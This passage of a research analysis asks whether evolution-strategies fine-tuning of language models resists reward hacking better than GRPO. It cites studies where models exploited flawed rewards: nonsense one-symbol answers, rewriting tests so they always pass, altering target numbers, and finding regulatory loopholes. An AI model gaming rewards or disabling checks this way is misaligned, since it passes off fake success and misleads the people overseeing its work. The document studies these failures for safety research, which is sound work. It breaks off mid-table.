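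The method that worked was Deng and colleagues' own. It first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which the weights move. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that lies in those directions. They had noticed that runs that hacked changed direction during training much more than clean runs did. This suggests that the exploit lay in a different part of weight space from honest solutions, and that flatness was a poor way to tell them apart. ES does not restrict updates this way, since its noise is equally likely to point in any direction.

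The study is preliminary and covers one model and one loophole, and the new method's inventors ran the baselines themselves. Stronger flatness penalties might have resisted the exploit for longer. Still, the exploit survived two methods designed to avoid sharp solutions, which is evidence that some exploits are not sharp enough for such methods to exclude.

### Are exploits sharp at all?

In the comments on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, one reader asked why ES should behave differently from policy gradients, since both estimate a slope of the average reward. Another answered that ES ends up in wider basins, so if an exploit needs precise weights, widely scattered copies may never land on it. The same commenter then doubted this answer. They reasoned that if one copy in 1,000 finds an exploit that scores 100 points and the rest score 1, the update moves towards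 that copy more than towards any other, which should make the exploit easier to find next time.

Because Qiu and colleagues use z-scores, the size of the exploit's reward makes no difference in this example. With a learning rate of half σ, the model moves about 1.6% of the way towards the lucky copy whether that copy earns 100 or a million. What happens next depends on how precisely the weights must be set for the exploit to work. Suppose that a copy hacks whenever its noise in one particular direction exceeds 3.1σ, which happens about once in 1,000 copies. After the first step, the chance rises to about 1.2 in 1,000. Later steps go further as more copies find the exploit, and if nothing else affected the scores, about half of the copies would be hacking within roughly twenty steps. If an exploit instead needed exact values in thousands of directions, fresh noise would break it in almost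 every new copy. The commenter's worry is therefore justified for exploits that tolerate noise, as in the first case, because smoothing offers little protection against them.

Another reason the first reader doubted that exploits are especially brittle is that reward hacking is "not a natural category" for the model or the reward function. People call a behaviour a hack because it differs from what they wanted, and what they wanted isn't recorded in the weights or the score. Hacks therefore won't necessarily share a geometric property such as sharpness.

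ES averages the proxy reward, not the true objective, over noisy copies of the model. Under the conciseness reward, any single character earns full marks on "3 + 5 =", so smoothing lowers the score of a model that answers "8" or "#" only when noise makes the answer longer or empty. A model that gives the same symbol to every question needs neither arithmetic nor knowledge, so noise might change its answers less than it changes correct ones, which would make the exploit the flattest solution available. Or noise might easily push such a model back to full sentences, which would make the exploit fragile. The published results don't show which is true, so smoothing is not an obvious explanation even for the conciseness experiment that prompted it.

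An exploit that the base model already uses, as in the experiment with the faulty answer checker, is more likely to survive small changes to the weights, and averaging over noisy copies of the model would then preserve it.

A reply to the sceptical reader pointed out that ES and GRPO ended at different points on Qiu and colleagues' plot of reward against KL divergence. This is evidence that the two methods find different solutions, but it doesn't show whether the hacked solutions are sharp, because nobody perturbed them.

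The reader proposed the right measurement, which is to add noise of increasing size to hacked models and see whether their reward falls faster than that of honest models. A search in October 2026 found no published measurement of this kind under ES. The hacked GRPO models from the conciseness experiment would be a good place to start. If they kept their reward under noise of σ = 0.001, ES could have settled on the same exploit, and something other than smoothing would have to explain its clean runs. If their reward collapsed and that of honest short-answering models did not, the result would be the first direct support for Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis.

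## Does ES optimize less, more slowly, or closer to the base model?

The ES runs may have avoided reward hacking for reasons other than smoothing. ES may have levelled off at a lower reward, learned too slowly to reach the exploit in 1,000 steps, or stayed closer to the base model. The proxy reward a run reached, the number of steps it took and the distance it moved the model are relevant to all three explanations.

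### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimized further against a proxy. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's score, which they called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's judgements and used these as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, separately using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

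As the model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and fitted the gold reward with two formulas:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy, and better proxies have higher peaks. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, reinforcement learning reaches its best gold reward at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of about 7. At a KL divergence of about 55, gold reward has fallen back to its starting value.

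Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize. A change unrelated to the reward raises the KL without raising the gold or proxy reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a lot. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. ES makes many changes unrelated to the reward, which is why we compare it with GRPO at equal proxy reward.

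Besides PPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same hump in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Quality often began to fall before the end of the first pass through the data. Nobody seems to have plotted the curve for ES.

In the conciseness experiment, ES reached about the same proxy reward as the GRPO runs that did not hack the reward. Qiu and colleagues did not report rewards for the hacked runs, which may have scored higher. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, so they could plot proxy reward against correctness for both methods without retraining.

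ES can also get worse with further training even when the proxy is not at fault. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that with fixed settings the training reward itself often rises, peaks and declines, under GRPO as well as ES. The paper attributes this to a landscape in which a few sharply curved directions account for most of the improvement. Training improves those directions quickly, while damage from random movement in the others builds up slowly. In over-optimization, by contrast, the training reward keeps rising and only an outside measure falls. Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) says that performance drops are natural and not necessarily a failure. This is reasonable for the training reward, but a developer who applied it to an outside measure could ignore the usual sign of hacking.

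### How far ES moves the model

Each ES step combines 30 random directions in a space with one dimension per weight, about 7.6 billion for Qwen-2.5-7B. If the gradient favours no particular weights, those directions capture on average 30 / 7.6 billion of its squared length, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues on similar grounds that nearly all the noise is at right angles to the useful direction, and that this makes plain ES ineffective and unstable on large language models. It instead searches a much smaller space built from descent directions. But plain ES did better than PPO and GRPO on Countdown, so the tiny fraction alone can't predict how well ES performs.

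The fraction is tiny mainly because the random part of the update is so long. The z-scores have a standard deviation of 1, and so does the noise along any fixed direction, so one update can move the model by at most about α along that direction. The full update has length α√(d/N), where d is now the number of weights. With α = 0.0005, that length is about 8.0, and (0.0005/8.0)² is again about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

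Over a run, the useful parts of the updates can add up in the same direction, while the random parts partly cancel. If the steps are nearly independent, each weight ends up about α√(T/N) from its starting value after T steps. The table gives this estimate for the three ES settings in the conciseness experiment.

| Noise σ | Learning rate α | Typical change in one weight | Length of the whole change | Most it can move along one fixed direction |
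|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.0014 | 126 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0029 | 252 | 0.5 |
| 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 0.0043 | 378 | 0.75 |

In the middle row, the model can move up to 0.5 along a useful direction. A noisy copy moves only about 0.001 along it, and ES can learn the direction only if movements that small change some copies' scores. The model can therefore move up to about 500 times as far as a noisy copy. Real runs fall short of this because the useful direction changes and other influences on the scores dilute the signal, but the limit still leaves plenty of room to reach high rewards.

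The limit of α per step prevents ES from moving quickly towards an exploit, however much reward the exploit earns. ES also doesn't slow down when there is little left to gain, because z-scores turn small differences in reward into steps as long as those for large differences. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* demonstrates this effect with only two pairs of noisy copies per step, where each pair uses one noise vector and its negative. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero for all three model sizes on both tasks. With raw differences in reward, which shrink as the model approaches a solution, none of the six combinations collapsed and five improved. A population of 30 makes each step less erratic but doesn't restore the automatic slowdown.

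### How often a step carries no signal

A step teaches ES nothing if all the copies score the same. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling* measures how often this happens to a single pair of copies when each answer is simply right or wrong. The approximate probability that the two copies tie is

q ≈ 1 / √(4π·B·p·(1 − p)·(1 − ρ))

where B is the number of questions, p is the model's accuracy and ρ measures how much the two copies succeed and fail on the same questions. Ties become more common with fewer questions, with accuracy near 0 or 1 and with copies that behave alike.

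The formula was checked on three Qwen models without training them, using noise of 0.001 and school mathematics problems. With 4 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's pairs tied 49.5% of the time, against a prediction of 46.9%. With 32 questions, they tied 13% of the time. Across the twelve configurations, the lowest tie rate was 12.5%, and a step needed between two and five pairs for a 95% chance that at least one would not tie. Even at the highest tie rate, the chance that 30 independent pairs would all tie is less than one in a billion.

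Loss of signal is thus a poor explanation for clean runs on tasks like these. The conciseness task is different because it has only two training questions. Once every copy answers both at the right length, the scores are identical and ES has nothing to learn from.

### What the weight changes look like

Qiu and colleagues compared how far individual weights moved in their Countdown runs with how far they would move in a random walk. For most models the two distributions were nearly indistinguishable, even though training had greatly improved the score. Most of the remaining difference was among changes near zero, and the team suspects numerical precision caused it.

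*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* tested the same idea across a whole run. The squared distance from the base model grew linearly with the number of steps, at 96.4% of the rate predicted by a pure random walk on Qwen3-4B and 102.4% on Llama-3.2-3B. The large weight matrices followed the prediction most closely, and the small normalization layers departed from it. A weight histogram is therefore nearly useless for telling whether ES has learned the task or an exploit, because the same random movement would hide either one.

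Qiu and colleagues found one systematic exception, in the conciseness run on Qwen-2.5-7B, where small weight changes were more common than in a random walk. They suggest that large models store behaviour redundantly, so many small changes are enough. Tied scores could also explain the result, though nobody has tested this. If all 30 copies matched the target lengths at some steps, their scores were identical, and a sensible implementation would leave the weights unchanged at those steps, making the total changes smaller. A single copy with a different score is enough to restore a full-length step, so the size of this effect would depend on how many steps ended in a complete tie.

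If an ES run froze because it had solved both training questions, it would not be moving slowly toward an exploit, and its low KL divergence would partly reflect the small training set.

### Good solutions near the pretrained weights

ES may need few directions because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that restricting fine-tuning to a small number of dimensions can work as well as changing all the weights. Liang and colleagues' account of curvature is a more recent version of this idea. If many combinations of weights affect the same few important directions, a random perturbation has a fair chance of helping.

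Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured that chance. They added random noise to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often a copy's score on a task improved by a given margin. The share of improving copies rose steadily with model size, though most of them did better on one task and worse on others. Gan and Isola then replaced step-by-step training with RandOpt, a method that tries thousands of random perturbations, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES, but it needs all 50 models when in use and did much worse with only one.

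Gan and Isola measured density with a noise scale of 0.005, five times that of a typical ES run. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, a perturbation at this scale has a length of about 436, farther than any conciseness run in the table above moved. An ES run of 1,000 steps therefore ends inside the region where they found their specialists, although it moves much farther than a GRPO run.

The measured density is that of high-scoring models, which are not necessarily good models. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7%. It corrected wrong answers on 12.3% of the test questions. On another 19.0%, the original answer was already right but in a format that the checker rejected. Correct formatting is a legitimate improvement, but this result shows how easily random noise changes the superficial features that a checker rewards. Perturbations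 that shorten answers are probably just as easy to find. It is unknown whether models that give one-symbol answers are also common around Qwen-2.5-7B, but they could be counted without any training.

Noisy copies that score higher than the original model become rarer once training has begun. Dailey and colleagues took checkpoints from Countdown and Sudoku runs every 100 steps and made 300 noisy copies of each at several noise scales. With more noise, the average reward fell and rewards varied more. Almost no copy beat its checkpoint at a scale of 0.001, but some did at 0.0001 and 0.00025. This is compatible with Gan and Isola's result, since a base model that scores poorly has more room for chance improvements than a checkpoint that has already learned the task. An exploit that is rare among noisy copies of the base model could be common among copies of a later checkpoint, or the reverse.

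### Closer in behaviour, further in weights

Whether ES stays close to the base model depends on how distance is measured. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence, using either ES (100 steps per task) or GRPO (no KL penalty).

| Measure | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance after the first task, Countdown | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Share of weights that hardly changed | 3.8% | 88.0% |
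| KL divergence on Countdown after training on it | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| KL divergence on Countdown after three more tasks | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) after all four tasks; base model 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |

After training on Countdown, ES had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO but changed the model's answers to Countdown problems less. This agrees with the conciseness result, but on Llama-3.2-3B the two methods' KL divergences on Countdown were almost the same, at 0.069 and 0.072. ES tended to change answers more than GRPO on tasks other than the training task. For example, training Qwen on mathematics shifted its chemistry answers by a median of 0.31 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO.

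ES also did not follow GRPO's path at a slower pace. The cosine of the angle between the two methods' updates was about 0.0001, so ES had moved only about 0.009 times as far as GRPO in the direction of GRPO's update. At that point ES was slightly more accurate on Countdown than GRPO (74.5% against 69.2%). Some of GRPO's movement may have been useless, but the simplest kind of slowness, in which ES would reach GRPO's solution given more time, looks unlikely.

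The useless movement in ES is not necessarily safe just because it is random. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theorem on a related problem, the loss of safety training during fine-tuning. If the sensitive directions are few and an update points in a random direction, the update is very unlikely to overlap much with them. The paper adds that real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction. The theorem also concerns only the share of an update that falls in the sensitive directions, and an ES update is so long that even a tiny share of it amounts to a random drift of 2.9σ along every fixed direction after 1,000 steps.

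In the earlier example, an exploit needs a shift of more than 3.1σ in one particular direction. With this drift, about one run in seven would end up there by chance, even if the exploit earned no extra reward. The example is artificial, and a real exploit may need many coordinated changes. Still, with random drift this large, we can't assume that the model stays where it was in the directions that matter.

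### Does a KL penalty prevent hacking?

Low KL divergence from the base model on the training task is the most plausible form of closeness that ES has shown. If this closeness prevents hacking, a KL penalty should prevent it too, and in several experiments the penalty helped. GRPO stopped producing nonsense in the conciseness runs when the penalty was large enough. A KL penalty also prevented the collapse of the larger model that Ackermann and colleagues trained with a language model as judge, although their sharpness penalty did better.

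Other results are less favourable to KL penalties. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. It acted much like early stopping, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Deng and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a loophole, using a KL coefficient of 0.001 in every run. Ordinary reinforcement learning still exploited the loophole, reaching a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but with slower learning.

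*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and analyzes what happens when a KL penalty limits how far the model may move from the base model. If errors in the base model's answers become rare fast enough as their size increases (light-tailed errors) and are independent of the true reward, loosening the penalty increases both true and proxy reward. If large errors become rare more slowly (heavy-tailed errors), a model can gain an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no gain in true reward.

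Suppose the base model's reward errors have a heavy tail, so that an error of size M occurs once in M² answers. An error of a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². A model that produces this error once in 1,000 answers gains an average of 1,000 points of reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If the probability of an error instead falls exponentially, as e⁻ᴹ, a model that produces an error of 1,000 once in 1,000 answers gains an average of one point at a divergence of about 1. A KL penalty therefore deters the second model but has little effect on the first.

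Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of existing reward models looked light-tailed. The conciseness reward cannot have a heavy upper tail, because its maximum is 0. But occasional hacking in that task is still possible when the average divergence is low. If the base model gives "#" a probability of one in a million, as in the earlier made-up example, a model that answers "#" 5% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model has a divergence of about 0.49 at that position. ES with σ = 0.0015 had an average divergence of 0.813, which by itself would not rule out such hacking.

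Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached a more positive conclusion about staying close, but with a different measure of distance. They define reward hacking as what happens when a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy stops doing so under optimization. Let r be that correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

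gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²) )

The χ² divergence, like KL, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, but it squares the change in each probability and divides by the original probability. With r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.40. With r = 0.5 and the same χ² and proxy gain, the true reward is not guaranteed to rise.

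χ² punishes answers that the base model almost never gives far more heavily than KL does. In the earlier example, a model that always opens with "8" has a KL divergence of 3.0 and a χ² of 19, and one that always opens with "#" has a KL divergence of 13.8 and a χ² of about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues reported that penalizing χ² worked better than the usual KL penalty in four realistic settings, including language-model training. ES has no penalty of either kind. Its low KL divergence is something that happened in particular runs, so it carries no guarantee for the next one.

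### Staying near a trusted direction

Deng and colleagues' method limits the direction of training rather than its distance. It keeps updates within the main directions of clean training and gives more weight to the strongest of these. In their clean runs, the main direction of the weight changes was similar at steps 20 and 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. In runs that hacked, the average was about 0.2 lower, and similarity in the worst layers sometimes fell below 0.1.

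With one direction, the runs had not started to hack after 400 steps. With five or ten, they reached a slightly higher peak in true reward but started to hack at about step 200. The method looked almost perfect after two passes through the data, but those figures probably come from about step 190. This estimate assumes that the reported batch size counts answers, with eight per prompt, which fits how quickly the unprotected run collapsed. The method therefore delayed hacking for much longer than the flatness penalties did, but it may not have prevented hacking with five or ten directions.

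Random drift in ES would make the warning sign unreliable. In a random walk, the change after 20 steps and the change after 80 steps have an expected similarity of about 0.5, whether or not the model is hacking. ES could be restricted to drawing its noise from trusted directions. *Hyper-ES* searches a small space built from descent directions, but it does so to speed up learning. Restricting the noise would help against exploits only if the directions came from clean examples, since a descent direction computed from a faulty reward can lead directly to the exploit.

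### What longer training should do

The explanations predict different outcomes for a conciseness run of about 10,000 steps. If ES is merely slower, the proxy reward should keep rising and nonsense should eventually appear, much as the Qbert exploit appeared only in the longer runs. A higher learning rate should shorten the delay, since the learning rate limits progress per step.

If ES optimizes less strongly than GRPO, its reward should level off and extra steps should make no difference. ES would then hack only under settings that let it reach a higher reward, and at equal proxy reward the two methods should hack about equally often. The evidence so far leans against this explanation on ordinary tasks, where ES has matched or beaten GRPO's scores. It remains possible on the conciseness task, because the rewards of the hacked runs are missing.

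If ES avoids reward hacking because it stays close to the base model, that protection should weaken with more training, since random drift grows with the square root of the number of steps. With α = 0.0005 and 30 copies, the drift passes Gan and Isola's noise scale of 0.005 after about 3,000 steps and reaches 0.009 after 10,000. There are already signs that drift does harm. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, the KL divergence on Countdown rose from 0.21 to 0.55 under ES while the model was learning other tasks, compared with 0.38 to 0.44 under GRPO. Running ES for 300 steps per task instead of 100 sharply reduced performance on earlier tasks.

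Such a run might break the model before it started reward hacking. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes pretrained models as sitting in a basin of the loss landscape. Models inside the basin perform almost identically, and models outside it lose all their abilities. A larger population would slow the drift out of the basin. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64. Performance declined late in training with the two smaller populations and kept improving with the two larger ones. In models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the curves for populations of 16, 32 and 64 stayed much closer together. Training reward can distinguish a broken model from a hacking one, because it falls when the model loses its abilities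 and stays high when the model has found an exploit.

On the conciseness task, ES could also stop learning. If all the perturbed copies matched the two target lengths, they would get the same reward, so z-scoring would leave no differences to learn from and the weights would stop changing. Another 9,000 steps would then leave the model unchanged, and finding no reward hacking would show only that two questions were too few to keep ES updating the weights.

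## Does sampling tokens find exploits that weight noise misses?

Qiu and colleagues' other explanation is that sampling at every position raises the chance of drawing "a single hacking action", such as the nonsense symbol in the conciseness runs. GRPO samples every token, so over a long run it will occasionally produce an answer that the base model almost never gives. If that answer scores well, GRPO makes it more likely. Under ES, each copy of the model answers greedily, so it never produces a token that it gives a low probability.

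An exploit can't spread under ES if no copy produces it, even if it tolerates a lot of weight noise, so this explanation doesn't depend on smoothing.

### Sixty thousand answers

In the conciseness experiment, GRPO sampled 30 answers to each of two questions at each of 1,000 steps, for a total of 60,000 answers. Suppose the model answers with a certain nonsense symbol one time in 10,000. If training left that probability unchanged, the symbol would appear about six times, and only one run in 400 would never produce it. If the probability were one in a million, only about 6% of runs would produce it.

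Sampling a symbol matters only while long answers are still common. A symbol in a group with 29 equally long sentences gets an advantage of about 5.4, which strongly reinforces it. Once the model nearly always answers "8", the symbol gets no advantage because it earns the same reward as the rest of its group. If GRPO shortened the answers within 200 steps, only the first 12,000 samples would count. The symbol would then appear 1.2 times on average, and about 30% of runs would miss it. This is consistent with only some GRPO runs hacking.

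A lucky draw also has to be reinforced strongly enough for the symbol to become common. If each appearance multiplied the symbol's probability by 1.2, six appearances would triple it, to about 1 in 3,300. If each appearance multiplied it by ten, three would bring it to 1 in 10. Qiu and colleagues report no data for estimating this growth.

### When a greedy copy writes the symbol

A noisy copy writes the symbol only if the noise makes it the most probable first token. In the earlier example, the model opens with "The" at a probability of 0.45 and with "8" at 0.40. If the symbol has a probability of 0.0001, the noise has to change its ratio to "The" by a factor of 4,500 to put it first, compared with a factor of only 1.125 for "8".

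The table shows estimates of how often this would happen among the ES copies' 60,000 answers, assuming that the change in the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed and ignoring the other tokens. In the last column, 100 different symbols share the same total probability.

| Method | One symbol at 1 in 10,000 | 100 symbols at 1 in a million each |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from an unchanged model | 6 | 6 |
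| Greedy copies, ratios typically change 2.7 times | about 0 | about 0 |
| Greedy copies, ratios typically change 7.4 times | 0.8 | 0.0002 |
| Greedy copies, ratios typically change 20 times | 150 | 40 |

Whether ES misses the exploit therefore depends on how strongly the noise affects the probabilities, which Qiu and colleagues do not report. Noise that typically changed probability ratios by a factor of 20 would probably garble ordinary sentences too, so the rows with weaker noise seem more realistic. In those rows, sampling finds the symbol far more often than greedy copies do. The gap is widest when many different symbols would earn the reward, as with nonsense under a length reward, because sampling adds up their probabilities while greedy decoding produces one only if it is the most likely token.

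The table describes the start of a run. By step 1,000, random drift has moved the model about 2.9σ in a typical direction, which also shifts the ratios. If noise typically changes the ratios by a factor of 2.7, drift alone would put the symbol first in about 0.2% of runs. This effect is small but grows with the length of the run.

Sampling has an advantage only for exploits that need one unlikely token. If an exploit needs three tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, sampling produces it one time in a million. A single change in the weights could raise all three probabilities together. Weight noise similarly gave the simulated humanoid a sideways walk that policy gradients never found, so it may also find some exploits needing several unlikely tokens that token sampling misses.

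### Decoding is a separate choice

ES does not require greedy decoding. Qiu and colleagues chose it so that any difference in score between copies comes from the weights. Copies could sample their answers instead. This would make the scores noisier, but each step would then include the same lucky tokens that occur in GRPO. The hybrid in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* already samples answers.

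GRPO can't always pick the most probable token, because all 30 answers to a question would be identical and every advantage would be zero. But it can sample rare tokens less often by using a temperature T below 1. This raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability from rare tokens to common ones. In the example above, the symbol's probability falls from 1 in 10,000 at a temperature of 1 to about 1 in 36 million at 0.5, and it would appear in about one run in 600. Developers can also exclude rare tokens by sampling only from the few most probable ones.

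If sampling explains the conciseness hacks, the resistance to them comes from greedy decoding rather than from evolution strategies themselves. Swapping the decoding rules would show this.

### Lower temperature and loopholes in regulations

Temperature had a much smaller effect on a different kind of exploit. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models in 72 simulated rule-governed settings, such as airline ticketing. The model wrote a plan, a second language model simulated and scored the outcome, and Dr.GRPO reinforced the better plans. For airline ticketing, the model learned to recommend "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller books a cheaper connecting flight and leaves at the connection.

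In 32 of the settings, the team removed amendments that had closed known loopholes from real regulations. They then measured recall, the share of removed amendments whose loophole the model rediscovered. The temperature test covered three of these settings, on insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy.

| Sampling temperature | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 |
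| 1.0 (default) | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 |

Recall rises modestly with temperature, as expected if random sampling helps discovery. But if each setting had ten amendments, as the rounded scores suggest, the drop from 0.70 to 0.57 is only four amendments out of 30, which chance could easily produce. Across five strengths of KL penalty, tested in the same way, recall ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 with no clear trend.

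A temperature of 0.3 would have cut the nonsense symbol's probability to about 1 in 2.5 trillion. At each position, the model also sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens, and only from as many of those as were needed to reach a combined probability of 80%, so a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would almost never have qualified. The loopholes survived because the model built them from ordinary words, in plans it was already fairly likely to write.

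The comparison with other search methods supports this reading. Liu and colleagues allowed each method 60 plans per setting. Best-of-n drew all its plans from the untrained model at once. Iterative prompting also left the weights unchanged, but it gave the model a growing list of rules that closed the loopholes found so far. EvoPrompt had a language model combine and rewrite a population of plans, and kept the highest-scoring ones. The table gives recall on the real regulations, on 20 synthetic settings with planted loopholes, and on 20 fictional versions of those.

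| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning led on the real regulations, EvoPrompt led on the synthetic settings by less than half a point, and best-of-n led on the fictional ones. EvoPrompt is an evolutionary method, but it changes the text of plans, not the model's weights, so its results don't show how ES would do. With best-of-n, the original model found about half of the loopholes in 60 samples without any training, so finding them took little exploration.

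### Exploits that the model already favours

Greedy decoding can't stop a model from using an exploit that is already its most probable answer, as may have happened with the faulty answer checker.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how decoding affects a learned exploit. They gave the model two program files, one with the Countdown puzzle and one with the test that checks the answer, and let it rewrite both. A model could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target number or making the test always succeed. They first trained eight models with GRPO, and two learned to cheat. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the conciseness experiment, did not.

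The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked answers from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated GRPO. This time Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct learned to disable the test. It cheated in 85.0% of answers when sampling at a temperature of 1 and in 96.3% when decoding greedily. This runs against Qiu and colleagues' argument, because greedy decoding suppresses an exploit that the model uses in a minority of answers but makes it more frequent once it is the model's most likely choice. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat through GRPO alone cheated about 60% of the time with either decoding method.

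The seeded models still began GRPO with hacking rates near zero. Greedy copies might therefore have missed the exploit at that stage, and ES might have delayed or avoided it, but Khalifa and colleagues did not run ES.

A prompt can also make an exploit more likely. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to elicit hacking on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Such a prompt affects every noisy copy, so ES would lose whatever protection it gets from not sampling unlikely tokens.

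Some models reward hack without a hint. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints results from a 2025 test by the evaluation organization METR. Hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt included "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when it asked for methods the designer likely intended. If ES started from such a model, the exploit would often already be the greedy answer.

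### How the starting probability affects hacking

If finding the exploit were the main obstacle to reward hacking, hacking should depend on how often the exploit appears before training. Prime Intellect, a company that provides reinforcement-learning tools, reports results that support this in part in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Its experiments used instruction-following tasks with a hidden reward for certain keywords. How often a pattern appeared before training often predicted whether training would amplify it. But no starting frequency was low enough to be safe, and training sometimes amplified patterns that started near 0%.

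In Countdown-Code, models hacked sooner when the preceding fine-tuning included a larger share of cheating examples. Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples each time, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. On Qwen2.5-3B, hacking levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger shares. On Llama-3.2-3B, hacking ended near 80% with all three shares, but took longer to get there with the 5% share. A low starting tendency to hack can therefore limit hacking in one model and only delay it in another.

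*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the largest dataset on this question, 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with loopholes. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hacked. A model with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than a model with a lower one. Onset also varied between repeated runs with identical settings, and it depended on the order of the problems and the learning rate.

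They varied the number of answers per problem from 16 to 64 and found that more answers could make hacking start earlier. This is directly relevant to the arithmetic for the conciseness runs. They attribute the effect to rare hacks, which a larger sample is more likely to include and GRPO then reinforces. Qiu and colleagues propose the same mechanism, and here it was observed in GRPO on a different task.

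Which exploit came to dominate depended on more than frequency, though. In one of the two loophole environments, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found many incorrect programs that happened to pass the visible tests and far fewer that hard-coded the expected outputs. Training amplified the hard-coding until it dominated, plausibly because hard-coding passes the visible tests reliably, whereas other incorrect programs pass only by luck.

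Other measurements also suggest that the visible hacking rate is an incomplete guide. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed the model on a set of hacked answers and obtained a score that rose about 40 training steps before the hacking rate did. The score predicted later hacking even among checkpoints that still rarely hacked. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced six kinds of hacking and found that they began at widely different times, depending on how closely each exploit was tied to the task.

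The starting probability of an exploit as rare as a nonsense symbol can be hard to measure. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* proposes comparing the hacking rate with the number of answers in a run, as in the calculation of 60,000 samples above. But many different texts can carry out the same hack, so an estimate based on only some of them is too low. Early in training, EleutherAI's estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. The probability is easier to measure in the conciseness task, because the exploit is only a character or two long. Adding up the probabilities of all such answers under Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct would show whether 60,000 samples were likely to include one, but Qiu and colleagues do not report that total.

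## Experiments that could separate the explanations

All the explanations fit the clean ES runs on the conciseness task, so separating them requires experiments where they predict different results. The table splits "ES optimizes less hard or more slowly" into weaker pressure, where ES's reward levels off below GRPO's, and slower progress, where ES reaches the same point as GRPO but later. The predictions assume a task on which GRPO hacks the reward at ordinary settings and ES does not.

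| Experiment | Smoothing | Weaker pressure | Slower progress | Staying near the base model | Exploration |
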